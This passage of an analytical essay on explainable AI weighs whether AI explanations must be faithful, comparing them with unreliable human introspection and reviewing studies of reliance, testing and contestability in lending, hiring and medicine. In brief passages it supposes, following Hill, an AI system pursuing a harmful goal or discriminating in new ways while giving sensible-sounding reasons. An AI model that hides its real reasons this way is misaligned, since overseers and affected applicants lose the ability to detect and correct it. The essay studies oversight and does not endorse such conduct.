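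The wider literature does not give a figure either. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people followed an AI when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong. The interventions tested, of which explanations were only one kind, had a positive effect in seven studies, a negative effect in five and no explicit effect in six. Participants were novices in 20 of the 22 studies, so the results may not hold for a trained overseer who works with the same system every day.

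A direct test would have to compare explanations at several levels of faithfulness, use a model that makes known mistakes, and record how often people override both wrong and right outputs. It would also need about 385 wrong outputs in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 40 to 50 per cent in the share of mistakes caught. If each person sees four wrong outputs, as in the used-car study, that means at least 96 people for each level of faithfulness, or 480 for five levels.

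## Does the unreliability of human justifications lower the standard for AI?

Before lenders used models, loan officers told rejected applicants why they had been refused, and hardly anyone measured how often the stated reasons were the real ones. Some philosophers conclude that it is unfair to hold AI systems to a higher standard. Whether they are right depends on how badly people misreport their reasons, and on whether overseers should accept a failing in an AI system because people share it.

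### How well people know their own reasons

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed experiments in which psychologists changed people's behaviour and asked them about their feelings. In one, people sat through a second series of painful electric shocks while doing a learning task. Some heard a good reason for repeating it (the research was important) and others a poor one (the experimenter was curious). People who heard the poor reason learned better the second time and had weaker physical reactions to the shocks, as if they had persuaded themselves that the shocks were not so bad. But they did not describe the shocks as significantly less painful.

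In another experiment, people who feared snakes listened to what they believed was their own heartbeat, which stayed steady when they saw pictures of snakes. Afterwards they went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who knew that the sound was not their heartbeat. But when the experimenters asked how frightened they were of snakes, their answers showed no sign of the change.

In most of the experiments in the review, people's behaviour changed but their reports did not. Nisbett and Wilson also wrote to the experimenters to ask how closely each person's report had matched that person's behaviour. Only three supplied the figures, and in all three the correlation was close to zero.

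Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain their own behaviour much as an observer would, by picking a cause that seems plausible. Their explanations are right only when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. A loan officer who refuses an applicant because of her debts will probably say so. If her accent put him off, he may well still cite her debts and believe they were the reason. On this account, human explanations sound plausible even when they are not faithful, and they are least likely to be faithful when the real reason is improper.

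Critics replied that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report, and that some of their supporting studies used unsuitable statistics. When the critics reanalysed one of these studies, they found clear evidence that participants had some access to their reasons.

The best-known demonstration in the 1977 article is still disputed. Shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair furthest to the right, but nobody gave its position as a reason. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that this does not discredit introspection, because the position was a cause of the shoppers' thinking and not a part of it. That may successfully defend introspection, but it is little help to an auditor, who wants to know which facts affected the choice, something the shoppers could not report.

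Johansson, Hall and colleagues observed in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006) that the earlier article was famous but that nobody was continuing its experiments. In their own method, called choice blindness, a participant picks the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter then uses sleight of hand to give him the other photograph and asks why he chose it. In the group's first published study, in 2005, 120 people made 15 choices each, and the experimenters swapped the photographs in three of them. Participants noticed only about 13 per cent of the swaps at the time. When they missed a swap, they usually explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by praising a feature that only the face they had rejected had.

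Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by disconnecting the two halves of the brain, and patients who have had this surgery can invent reasons even more strikingly. In one experiment, the half of a patient's brain that controlled his speech saw a chicken's claw, and the other half saw a snowy scene. When he had to pick matching pictures, his right hand chose a chicken and his left hand a shovel. He explained that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The experimenters knew this was wrong because they had prompted the choice themselves with the snowy scene, just as researchers plant a cue in a model to test an explanation method. The case shows that a person can invent a reason without noticing, but not how often people with intact brains do so.

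People can do better with help. In 2013 Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the choice-blindness experiment, but had a trained interviewer help participants describe in detail how they had made some of their choices. For those choices, participants noticed 80 per cent of the swaps. So the failures in the original experiment were partly due to how casually people normally attend to their choices. But participants only had to remember which photograph they chose to notice a swap. They could still be wrong about why they chose it, and no bank will provide a trained interviewer for every refusal.

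None of this research measures how often loan officers, doctors or judges misreport their reasons. Psychologists designed the experiments to elicit mistaken explanations, by using causes that were hard to notice or by tricking people about their choices, so the failure rates cannot be applied to ordinary work. The research does show that a person's fluent, sincere explanation is weak evidence of what caused their decision.

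### The double standard argument

Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and Gavaghan (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, use evidence of this kind to argue that critics hold AI to an unrealistically high standard. They cite a researcher who thinks human credit checkers are more likely to approve a well-dressed applicant than a dishevelled one. They add that prejudicial publicity seems to affect judges about as much as it affects jurors, and that a judge who has settled on a fair outcome may go looking for a precedent to support it. They also say that appeal courts seldom reopen a judge's use of discretion or view of whether a witness was telling the truth.

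Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out their case as two premises and a conclusion:

1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision makers.
2. If that is so, it is a mistake to worry that opaque AI should be more transparent.
3. It is therefore a mistake to worry about this.

Zerilli and colleagues support the first premise with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we can describe the same behaviour in terms of physics, how a system is built, or beliefs and desires. If Mary stays in on Saturday night because she is saving for a house, that explains her decision without any account of her neurons. Human decision makers only have to give explanations in terms of beliefs and desires. Zerilli and colleagues think that AI can supply something similar by reporting how much each factor counted or what would have changed the result. For example,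 an insurer could tell a driver that she would have qualified for its cheapest rate if she had done no more than 10 per cent of her driving at night.

Hill's conclusion is broader than that of Zerilli and colleagues, who support a right to an explanation and agree that transparency is desirable. They object to demands for an AI system's inner workings, and to proposals such as one made by a UK House of Lords committee in 2018. The committee wanted to keep AI out of decisions that substantially affect someone's life unless the system could generate a full explanation of its decisions, even if that delayed its use. Their argument against such demands is persuasive, because a printout of a neural network would help a refused loan applicant no more than a scan of the loan officer's brain.

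The argument is less persuasive about faithfulness, because "transparent" can mean two things in the first premise. If it means that the decision maker offers reasons people can follow, AI explanations already meet the human standard. If it means that the stated reasons are the ones that drove the decision, someone would have to measure how faithful human and AI explanations are and compare the results.

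The ambiguity matters because unfaithful reasons are good enough for some purposes. An appeal court mainly asks whether a judge's reasons support her ruling, which they can do even if she reached it on a hunch. Similarly, "existing debts are high relative to income" might justify refusing a loan whatever factors the model used. But an applicant who suspects that the lender refused her because of her sex needs to know what actually led to the decision, and a good justification that played no part in it could hide that.

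The second premise depends on our being content with human decision makers as they are. Young (2022) describes research by Bonezzi and colleagues suggesting that people are less troubled by human decisions because they wrongly believe they understand them. This supports Zerilli and colleagues' suspicion that the public overrates human transparency, but it also weakens their argument. If people are content only because they are mistaken, their contentment is not evidence that human explanations are good enough.

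Institutions are less trusting than the public. They let people appeal, require second signatures and keep records. The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure argues that social checks like these can make up for the limits of individual minds. Zerilli and colleagues reply that the checks are weaker than they look, because rights of appeal are narrow and having to justify a decision to a group does not guarantee a good justification. They cite an experiment in which people were more willing to let someone jump the queue for a photocopier if she added that she had to make copies, which gave them no real reason to let her go first. Their reply gives organisations a reason to check their staff more carefully, but it is not a good argument for checking AI less.

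### What the reasons leave hidden

Hill accepts the first premise but disputes the second. He argues that two decision makers may reveal the same amount about their reasons and still differ in what they keep hidden. He begins with an extreme case from the literature on AI risk, a system that turns the universe into paper clips because that is the best way to carry out its instructions. However poorly people understand themselves, nothing in their hidden thinking would lead them to do that, but an AI system might do it while giving reasons that sound sensible.

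His other example is discrimination. He writes that people will go on being racist in predictable ways, whereas AI may find new ways to be racist and to hide it. He concludes that human opacity is more "stable, uniform, and safe" than the opacity of AI systems, which change quickly and learn from very different data.

Human decisions do not look especially safe when the real reasons for them are hidden. Ordinary motives have produced wars and persecution, and many of the officials involved gave respectable reasons. Similarity among human decision-makers also has drawbacks as well as benefits. If most loan officers share a prejudice, an applicant will face it at one bank after another.

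Hill's point about predictability is stronger. An overseer who reads a colleague's reasons can fill in some of what he leaves out, because she knows what tired, hurried or prejudiced people are like. If he cites "poor presentation" for every applicant with a foreign accent, she can reasonably suspect prejudice. She would not guess that a model relied on the time of day an applicant submitted the form, or that a classifier of newsgroup messages relied on the word "Posting". The same omission therefore does more harm in an explanation of a model, because the reader is less able to supply the missing factor.

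Zerilli and colleagues could accept all this. They hold that the standard should depend on what is at stake, not on who or what decides, and a decision maker with stranger and more dangerous hidden processes raises the stakes. Hill agrees that the same rule should apply to everyone. He says we should not entrust decisions to people either if they varied as much as AI systems and were as indifferent to human concerns. The two sides therefore agree about fairness but disagree about the facts. Given these differences between AI systems and people, equal transparency does not settle whether AI explanations are accurate enough, and the second premise fails as a general rule.

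Hill does not show that better explanations are the right remedy. He wants AI to be more transparent because its hidden processes are more dangerous, but testing a system or limiting what it may do could also reduce the danger. His argument does rule out, as a remedy, making the system give more of the plausible reasons that people give.

### When the mechanism matters

Other critics argue that algorithms should meet a higher standard than humans, partly because they can. People design algorithms, can inspect and change them, and are responsible for their design, whereas nobody is responsible for how a brain is wired. When a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in 2018, killing 189 people, faulty data from a single sensor had led the flight software to push the nose down. An explanation in terms of the software's beliefs would show only that it treated the aircraft as climbing too steeply.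 To prevent another crash, engineers had to know that the software was built to rely on one sensor.

Zerilli and colleagues have a reasonable answer, which is that a crash investigator and a refused loan applicant have different questions, and only the investigator needs to know the mechanism. We look for mechanisms in people too when something goes wrong, for instance when a neurological disorder makes someone shout obscenities. The crash example also makes access to a system's design seem more informative than it usually is. Engineers wrote the flight software as instructions they could read, but a lender's neural network contains no such instructions.

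The critics also argue, much as Robbins does, that some models rely on patterns nobody can put into words. A network that recognises dogs may depend on a quantity calculated by multiplying the values of several pixels and taking powers and roots of them. If so, the first premise is false for these models, because nobody can explain them the way people explain themselves.

A defender can reply that human judgement probably looks just as strange at the level of neurons, yet we still predict people fairly well from their reasons. By Dennett's own test, a description in terms of beliefs and reasons is legitimate if it reliably predicts behaviour. The reply is fair, but it makes the first premise a claim that someone has to test for each model and each explanation method. If "it saw a snout" predicts how the network's answer changes when the snout is covered, the explanation passes Dennett's test.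 Otherwise, the overseer has no human-style explanation to settle for. The critics could then offer only a description of the network's design, which for a large network would be accurate but almost useless to her.

### Reasons that guide later decisions

In *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, Peters (2022) accepts that people sometimes invent their reasons, but he argues that giving a reason changes what they do next. Suppose a manager says she rejected a candidate for lack of experience. If she hires someone with less experience a week later, her colleagues will call her inconsistent, so she has an incentive to act on her stated reason from then on, even if it had no influence on the first decision. Philosophers call this mindshaping. It makes the stated reason a better guide to her later decisions than to the one she was explaining.

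Follow-up studies of choice blindness give him some support. When Johansson and colleagues later asked the same people to choose between the same two faces, they chose the one they had been tricked into defending. Strandberg and colleagues asked people to rate a political statement, then told some of them that they had supported the opposite view. Many did not notice and justified a view they had never held. Their attitudes shifted toward that view, and the shift was still there a week later, especially among those who had given reasons.

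Explanation software normally doesn't change the model it explains. Peters imagines a model that predicts reoffending from ethnicity, and software that wrongly reports age as the reason because the two are correlated in the records. The model keeps using ethnicity until a programmer finds the mistake, however often the software reports age. A human official who gave age as the reason would tend to start using it. Peters adds that people may trust a machine's reasons too much because they are used to speakers who feel bound by what they say.

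Even if Peters is right about people, the first candidate gets no benefit. The manager's reason for rejecting him is still false and will mislead an auditor who reviews the decision. Mindshaping can also entrench a mistake, since people in Strandberg's experiment adopted views because of a trick.

There is also little evidence for the wider claim. The experiments show that people stick to choices they have defended, but not that a stated reason governs how they treat other cases. Peters infers that it usually does from how seldom people accuse each other of inconsistency. But people need to compare someone's decisions to notice inconsistency, and nobody at a bank reads one officer's thousand refusals side by side. An officer who dislikes an applicant can nearly always cite a true fact about debts or employment. He can give respectable reasons for years while applying them strictly only to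 people he dislikes.

The contrast with AI is also less fixed than it seems. Peters argues that forcing a model to follow its stated reasons would make it less accurate and so defeat the purpose of using a complex model. He assumes for the sake of argument that accuracy requires opacity, which Rudin denies. Turan and colleagues' image classifier already decides from a short list of selected concepts, so the listed concepts do affect its answer. A bank that discovers a false explanation can also retrain the model or replace the explanation method. Peters deliberately compares one person with one AI system and leaves out combinations of the two, but a bank's model is always part of such a combination. If the bank tells applicants that ethnicity plays no part in its decisions, they can criticise the bank, and the bank can act on the criticism. The bank's commitment has value only if it checks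 whether the statement is true.

### Standards that depend on the setting

In medicine, AI is often compared with established practice rather than with doctors' reasoning. Alex John London introduced this version of the double standard argument in 2019. He asks why AI systems should have to be explainable when doctors prescribe drugs that work in trials even if nobody understands how they work. *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare* (Freyer, Groß and Lipprandt, 2024) reviews 44 papers on whether AI that supports medical decisions has to be explainable. Of these, 27 argued against a general requirement and 17 for one.

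Freyer and colleagues describe several replies to London. One is that a hidden factor is more likely to distort evidence for an AI system's performance than evidence for a drug. Another is that doctors, unlike an opaque system, can give at least some useful information about how they reached a decision.

The drug comparison may also be less welcome to defenders of AI than the argument about human self-knowledge, because it implies a need for testing. Doctors can prescribe a drug without knowing why it works because trials have measured how often it helps and how often it causes particular side effects. This doesn't settle whether measured results can replace explanations altogether. But if a hospital does rely on explanations, the comparison suggests that it should know how often they mislead, for example by hiding the real basis of a diagnosis.

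Fourteen of the papers in the review support a relative standard, under which the required level of explanation depends on context, which might include current best practice, the risks and benefits, or what patients and doctors value. *Justice and the normative standards of explainability in healthcare* (Kempt, Freyer and Nagel, 2022) examines the tendency to accept lower standards in particular settings and defends "local relative explainability".

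A relative standard makes sense where the alternative to AI is worse care or none. A system that reads X-rays well but gives poor explanations may be a great improvement for a rural clinic with no radiologist, while a teaching hospital with six radiologists can do without it. But the same reasoning could give the least reliable explanations to the patients who have the fewest doctors, and the clinic has fewer specialists who could notice a bad explanation. A relative standard is therefore easier to defend for how accurate explanations must be than for how much staff must be told about their accuracy. The clinic may accept explanations that are wrong more often, but its staff need to know the error rate at least as much as the hospital's radiologists do.

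### What the human comparison supports

People who point to human fallibility may be arguing that AI explanations need not be perfect, that they need only be as accurate as human ones, or that nobody needs to know how accurate they are.

It does follow that AI explanations need not be perfect. If a bank may let its staff refuse loans and explain their decisions imperfectly, a perfect explanation cannot be a condition of making such decisions. This is a modest conclusion, since any explanation simpler than the model is imperfect anyway. But the comparison also has a practical implication, because banning AI over imperfect explanations would return the decisions to people whose explanations are also imperfect.

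Anyone arguing that it is acceptable for AI explanations to be as bad as human ones would need to show that human explanations are good enough for the task, not merely tolerated because nothing better was available, and that errors in both do similar harm. They would also need to know how bad human explanations are. Peters reports that Zerilli, in a later paper, proposes that AI explanations should predict a system's decisions at least as accurately as human explanations predict human decisions. Peters knew of no study that had compared the two.

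For such a study, researchers could write loan applications in which income, debts and postcode vary independently, have officers decide on them and give reasons, and work out from the decisions which factors each officer used. They could do the same with a model and its explanation software.

Even then, matching the human figure would show only that the software's explanations were as reliable as those the auditor would otherwise get, not that they were good enough. Suppose officers failed to mention the postcode in 60 per cent of the decisions it had affected, and the software failed to mention it in 40 per cent. The software would do better than the officers, but the auditor relying on its explanations would still miss two in five of the improper decisions. If the officers' figure were 1 per cent and the software's 3, the software would fail the comparison, though the auditor might find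 its explanations accurate enough.

Even if human justifications are unreliable, it does not follow that nobody needs to know the error rate of AI explanations. Anyone who says that AI explanations are no worse than human ones is making a claim about that rate, and saying that nobody needs to know it undermines the claim. Banks have long accepted reasons from officers without knowing how often those reasons were wrong, largely because this is hard to measure, but it may be easy to measure for a model.

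A defender's best response is that this would create a new double standard, because explanations would be measured when they come from machines but not when they come from people. But Zerilli and colleagues favour regularly monitoring the results of high-stakes decisions, whether a person or a machine makes them. If that rule is applied consistently, a bank that tests its model for undisclosed reliance on postcodes should also test its staff as far as it can. This removes the double standard by expecting more of people, which is at least as fair as expecting less of AI.

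### Scale, shared errors and testing

Zerilli and colleagues argue that decisions with wide effects call for greater transparency, whether people or machines make them. They are responding to the common view that AI should meet a higher standard because one model can decide about millions of people. They reply that some human decisions reach just as far. A ruling by a national supreme court binds everyone in the country, and a head of government can send an army to war. Scale is therefore no reason to treat AI as a special case. Under their rule, though, a model that decides every application at a large bank should still meet a higher standard than a single loan officer, because far more people depend on it.

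Scale also changes how errors are distributed. Suppose that 5 per cent of loan officers, scattered across many banks, refuse everyone from a certain district and give some other reason. An applicant from that district who tries three banks has about a 1 in 8,000 chance of meeting such an officer every time. If all three banks instead use the same model, and it has a 5 per cent chance of having the same fault, her chance of three such refusals is 1 in 20. She would also get the same false explanation each time, and the consistency would make it more convincing. The average number of unjust refusals is the same in both cases, but with the shared model they fall repeatedly on the same people.

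The contrast is sharpest if officers' prejudices are independent, but often they are not. When most officers share a prejudice, they also make the same mistakes. Models can also differ from one another if banks train them on different data.

However, a shared error is easier to find. Suppose a fault in a model changes its decision in 10 per cent of applications when only the postcode changes. A tester who runs 29 pairs of applications that differ only in postcode has about a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one decision change. If the model always gives the same answer to the same input, one change proves that the postcode matters. To test 100 officers as thoroughly, she would need 2,900 pairs, and a single change would prove little, since an officer might decide the same application differently on another occasion. Once she finds the model's fault, engineers can correct it everywhere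 at once, and she can repeat the test to see whether the correction worked.

A hidden error in the explanations of a widely used model does more concentrated harm than scattered human errors, and it is easier to measure. These are reasons to demand information about AI explanations more strictly than anyone has about human ones, but they do not by themselves show that AI explanations must be more accurate. If a bank knows that its software's explanations leave out the postcode in 5 per cent of the decisions the postcode affected, it can look for those cases by other means.

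The strongest consideration on Zerilli and colleagues' side is that a stricter standard can also leave applicants worse off, if it keeps out a model that decides more accurately and discriminates less than the officers it would replace. That is a serious objection to requiring complete explanations, or to requiring readable models where these really are less accurate. It is a much weaker objection to requiring a lender to test the explanations it already gives, since the lender can usually do so without giving up the model.

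Being able to rerun a model also makes its explanation matter less when an applicant disputes a single fact, such as her recorded income, because a loan officer can enter the correct figure and see whether the decision changes. If a colleague refused the applicant, the officer can ask him whether the correct figure would have changed his mind, but has only his word.

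## Is a well-tested system acceptable without explanations?

If tests show that a system decides well, an overseer may not need explanations of its decisions, and the accuracy of those explanations would then not matter. Several philosophers hold roughly this view. In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, Buijsman (2026) describes three versions of it and argues against them.

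London's 2019 version of the argument concerns medicine. He argues that where doctors do not understand what causes a disease or why a treatment works, they should not prefer an explainable system to a more accurate one. Suppose an opaque program finds 92 of every 100 cancers and an explainable one finds 85. A hospital that chooses the explainable program misses seven more cancers in every 100. The argument applies only where the opaque program is more accurate, and Buijsman cites several studies that found no clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability.

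Durán and Jongsma (2021) defend computational reliabilism, a version of the philosophical view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. On this view, a doctor can justifiably trust a program's chemotherapy dose because the program usually gets doses right, even if she cannot say how it chose this one. The evidence of reliability has to include more than test scores. Durán lists formal methods, measures of the algorithm's performance, the competence of experts and the research culture behind the system. A program that rated people's criminality from photographs of their faces would not count as reliable even with good test scores, because experts know that facial structure is not a reliable sign of criminality.

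This standard is stricter than accuracy alone, but experts can judge a program's inputs more easily than how it uses them. They would rightly accept chest X-rays as evidence of disease, so they could approve the hospital model that was picking up the word "portable" printed on the images. Testing the model on X-rays from other hospitals might have exposed the fault, but testing it on the same kind of data would not have, because two models can have identical test results and still work differently.

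Krishnan (2020) considers three reasons for demanding explanations and rejects all of them. The first is that decision makers need explanations to justify trusting a system. She gives the reliabilist answer that a system's reliability can justify that trust. The second is that explanations are necessary for detecting discrimination. She replies that developers can compare outcomes across groups and correct a bias without examining the model's inner workings. The third is that people need explanations when they disagree with an AI system. She thinks it is enough for them to know which features the system considered.

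Comparing approval rates can show that a lender refuses more women than men, but equal rates do not prove that sex did not affect the decisions. A model could refuse some women because of their sex and approve others for equally bad reasons. Testers can detect this by changing the sex on each application and running the model again, so Krishnan's conclusion still holds if the lender runs this test as well as comparing approval rates.

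Babic, Gerke, Evgeniou and Cohen (2021) warned against post-hoc explanations in health care and would rely on clinical trials instead. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) develop the idea by comparing AI with drugs, as London does. They argue that people trust a drug such as paracetamol because of the trials and the institutions that oversee them. That trust would disappear if people thought the regulator had no interest in patient safety. All these authors set the standard for explanations at or near zero, but they still demand a great deal of evidence about the system.

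### Accuracy in tests and accuracy in use

Buijsman first accepts, for the sake of argument, his opponents' view that only outcomes matter. He replies that tests usually measure how well the system does by itself, but in high-risk settings a person normally makes the final decision. If a loan officer can override a model, the bank's decisions will be as accurate as the model's only if she overrides it at the right times.

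One of his main examples is an experiment in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023), in which 200 people judged whether a hotel review was genuine or fake, saw an AI's answer, and could then change their own. Schemmer and colleagues recorded the first answer because someone who ends up agreeing with the AI may have held that view already. People find the task hard. In an earlier study cited in *Dissenting Explanations* (2023), they got at most 62 per cent right unaided, while a simple classifier got about 87 per cent.

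According to Buijsman, the AI in this experiment was 86 per cent accurate, but people in the control group were right 55.5 per cent of the time before seeing its answers and 53.9 per cent afterwards. When they disagreed with the AI, they kept their own answer 72 per cent of the time. He concludes that the AI's accuracy made no difference because people did not follow it.

These figures are hard to reconcile if the AI was right about 86 per cent of the reviews people saw. A review is either genuine or fake, so whenever a person and the AI disagree, exactly one of them is right. If people switch in 28 per cent of disagreements, whether or not the AI is right, then:

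change in accuracy = 0.28 × (AI's accuracy − person's initial accuracy)

If the AI is right 86 per cent of the time, people's accuracy should rise by 8.5 points, to 64 per cent. For their accuracy to fall to the reported 53.9 per cent, they would have had to follow wrong advice far more readily than right advice. But if the AI was right about only half the reviews, the formula gives 54.0 per cent, which almost exactly matches the reported figure.

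Researchers sometimes choose items on which an AI does unusually badly, to study its mistakes. *Dissenting Explanations* used 20 hotel reviews in its experiment, and its model was wrong about eight of them. The 86 per cent may therefore describe the model's performance on a larger set of reviews. If so, the experiment suggests that people could not tell good advice from bad, but not that they failed to make use of a highly accurate system.

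Buijsman's other main example is an experiment with professional recruiters. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua hired 181 of them to assess 44 job applications each. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills, so he knew each applicant's score in mathematics. The recruiters had to decide whether each applicant was good enough at mathematics to be interviewed for a software job. Some had no AI, and others had one that was right about 75 per cent, about 85 per cent or 100 per cent of the time. The recruiters knew how accurate their AI was, and they practised with feedback before the 32 decisions that counted.

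Recruiters with the 75 per cent AI spent longer on each application and did better than those with the 85 per cent AI. But the difference in performance was statistically significant only when Dell'Acqua weighted answers by the recruiters' confidence, not when he counted decisions simply as right or wrong. Both groups also did better on average than recruiters with no AI. In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) estimates from the published results that recruiters were right 72.3 per cent of the time with no AI, 75.4 per cent with the weaker one and 74.4 per cent with the stronger one. He doubts that the difference between the two AI groups would replicate, because their instructions differed so little and the result only just reached statistical significance. The instructions also praised the stronger AI more warmly, so he cannot tell whether the wording or the stated accuracy caused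 the effect.

Dell'Acqua explains his result with a mathematical model of effort. Suppose a recruiter thinks an application is worth checking only if the AI has more than a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. She would check everything with the weaker AI and nothing with the stronger one. The model assumes that checking always produces the right answer, so she would be right every time with the weaker AI and 85 per cent of the time with the stronger one. But real recruiters working by themselves were right only about 72 per cent of the time. Those with the stronger AI would have done about ten points better if they had accepted all its recommendations, so their main problem was overriding it too often.

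Other studies also suggest that people adjust poorly to a system's accuracy. Buijsman describes an experiment by Yin and colleagues (2019) in which people agreed with a model 81 per cent of the time when told it was 95 per cent accurate, and 75 per cent of the time when told it was 60 per cent accurate. Still, knowing a model's accuracy may help people more than seeing an explanation. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalyses an earlier hotel-review experiment and finds that people who knew the model's accuracy were better at telling when to rely on it than people who saw heat-map explanations.

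The evidence supports Buijsman's claim that a system's accuracy does not carry over to the people who use it, but it does not show that explanations are the remedy. Collins instead concludes from the recruiters' results that people should not be involved in simple prediction tasks like this one. His proposal is harder to apply to real hiring, where nobody has a list of the right answers to show that the AI is better. Where right answers are available, a hospital or bank can test its staff and the system together. Buijsman accepts that if an opaque system still produces better results in use, there is no outcome-based argument for replacing it with a less accurate but explainable process.

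### Contesting and correcting mistakes

Buijsman also argues that an unexplained mistake is harder to correct. A refused loan applicant can correct a false income figure if she knows what data the lender used. But if the data are right and the model weighed them badly, she can't contest the refusal without knowing how the model reached it. Henin and Le Métayer (2021) propose letting people suggest a different dividing line between approval and refusal, which the system would compare with its own. Buijsman objects that nobody knows exactly where an opaque model's dividing line is, so it is hard to show what the alternative would change or why it would be better.

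Developers have a similar difficulty when they try to find the cause of a mistake. When Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, the cause was easy to guess from the moon's shape and colour. Many mistakes have less obvious causes, which an explanation might help engineers find. Buijsman admits that this may be partly wishful thinking, because even when engineers know the cause, they can often do little except retrain the model on different data. Engineers can sometimes do without an explanation by changing facts in the input and running the model again, but they first have to work out which facts might matter.

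Some philosophers would want explanations even if they made no difference to outcomes. Vredenburgh (2022) argues that people have a right to the information they need to pursue their interests within a system of rules and to hold others to account. Buijsman agrees, but notes that a lender could meet part of this demand by publishing its system's goals, error rates and biases. People could then object to the system as a whole, though an applicant still could not challenge the reasoning in her own case.

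Buijsman concedes that current explanation methods rarely provide what he asks for. In most studies, feature attributions and counterfactuals have done little or nothing to improve people's decisions, and the written explanations that Mishra and colleagues tested did not help people tell right verdicts from wrong ones.

He answers that the explanations in such studies usually don't help people predict the system's outputs either. The methods therefore failed to give people understanding, and the results cannot show what understanding would achieve. This defence is reasonable, but only a few studies support him. In one, by Spatola (2024), people solved puzzles with a chatbot that gave either answers alone or answers with explanations. Those who saw only answers relied on it more, and kept relying on it just as much after it became less accurate. In others, such as the maze experiment, the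 explanation helped by making the answer easy to check, not by describing how the model worked.

### Roles that leave the reasons to people

A strict requirement for explanations would rule out opaque AI in high-risk decisions, since no current method could satisfy it. Buijsman instead proposes limiting the system's role so that the person who makes the final decision can explain it without referring to the system. He advises against systems whose output is the decision itself, or something close to it, because people can then only accept or correct that output.

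A health insurer described by Zerilli and colleagues passes this test. Its system scores each claim, automatically pays those above a certain score and sends the rest to employees, who assess them without using the AI. Only employees refuse claims, so anyone refused can get reasons from a person who examined the claim, for example that the policy does not cover the treatment. Nobody is likely to contest the automatic payments, and the insurer regularly checks them for mistakes.

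A loan officer who has to confirm or override a model's refusal fails the test. Suppose she would have approved the loan but refuses it because the model puts the risk of default at 30 per cent. She cannot explain her decision without that figure. If she cites the applicant's debts instead, she is guessing at the model's reasons. The bank could pass the test by copying the insurer and letting the model approve the safest applicants, while an officer decides on the rest without seeing its score.

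This arrangement may make the decisions less accurate. If the officer predicts risk less accurately than the model, the bank will wrongly refuse some people so that it can explain its refusals, the kind of trade London objects to. The loss may be smaller if the person and the system assess each case separately and the organisation combines their answers. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that this method is more accurate than showing people the AI's advice.

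Buijsman's example of such separation is a Swedish breast-screening trial in which an AI system replaced one of the usual two radiologists. The hospital recalled a woman for tests if either the AI or the remaining radiologist flagged her scan. The trial saved work and detected more cancers. But if only the AI flagged a woman's scan, nobody can explain her recall without mentioning the AI. Buijsman accepts that recalling healthy women has downsides, and defends the practice on the grounds that the final diagnosis does not depend on the AI.

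In the insurer's arrangement, the AI can also influence decisions without appearing in any of the reasons. Suppose two districts submit the same number of sound claims, and the system sends employees 200 of the first district's and 400 of the second's. If employees wrongly refuse 5 per cent of the sound claims they see, they will refuse 10 people in the first district and 20 in the second. Each refusal will come with an employee's reasons, none of which mentions the district. An auditor can detect the difference only by comparing outcomes, so Buijsman's proposal still needs the kind of testing Krishnan recommends.

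### Which decisions need an explanation?

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, objects to any general rule that AI must be explainable. He argues that the need for an explanation depends on the decision, not on who or what makes it. He would expect his daughter to explain why she hit her brother, but not why she suddenly started dancing. Similarly, a bank's fraud detector does not need to explain why it locked a card, because the customer can confirm that the payment was genuine.

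Robbins also discusses software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It was right 93 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for human operators, and detected cases 30 seconds sooner on average. He argues that it cannot cause harm, because if it misses a case the operator is no worse off than without it. In a footnote, he mentions a colleague's worry that operators might stop suspecting cardiac arrest unless the software detects it. The evidence on reliance makes this a serious objection. An output's risk depends partly on what people do with it, so an organisation has to study the software in use before deciding that no explanation is necessary.

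Robbins would not allow machine learning at all for decisions that do need explaining, such as loan refusals. He argues that an explanation is useful only if the overseer knows which reasons are acceptable. But if she knows that, programmers can write those reasons into ordinary rules, and the bank doesn't need machine learning.

Babic and colleagues reply that people may know which factors are acceptable without knowing how much weight each deserves. A law school might agree to consider only grades and an admission test, then use machine learning to find the combination that best identifies talented students. With two factors the school could probably use a readable model, but the reply also applies to longer lists. An overseer can also recognise a bad reason without having a complete list of acceptable ones. For example, she can overturn a loan refusal based on race without knowing everything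 that makes someone a good borrower.

### Justified decisions with unknown reasons

Babic and colleagues argue that people affected by a decision are mainly owed a justification, which a system's owner can give without knowing how the system works. They distinguish motivating reasons, which lead someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. In one of their examples, a man donates blood to find out whether he has a disease, because this is less trouble than asking his doctor for a test. This motivating reason explains the donation but does not justify it, since he could have gone to his doctor without putting anyone at risk.

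Babic and colleagues argue that LIME and SHAP are meant to provide a model's motivating reasons but fail to do so, whereas a justification requires only normative reasons. If an algorithm places a patient low in the queue for a kidney, the hospital should be able to show that the order is ethically acceptable, for instance because the patients ahead of him need a transplant more urgently or are more likely to benefit. People have to do this moral reasoning, and they may do it after the algorithm has produced the queue. Babic and colleagues conclude that a model can be trusted if it is both reliable and justifiable, even if nobody can explain it.

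This standard has a practical advantage, because an overseer can check a justification against the patients' records. If the hospital claims to treat the sickest first, she can see whether it did. Babic and colleagues would also have the hospital examine the overall pattern of its decisions. If the hospital turned away Black patients four times as often as white patients, it would have to find out whether the white patients were sicker or whether it was failing to recognise illness in Black patients.

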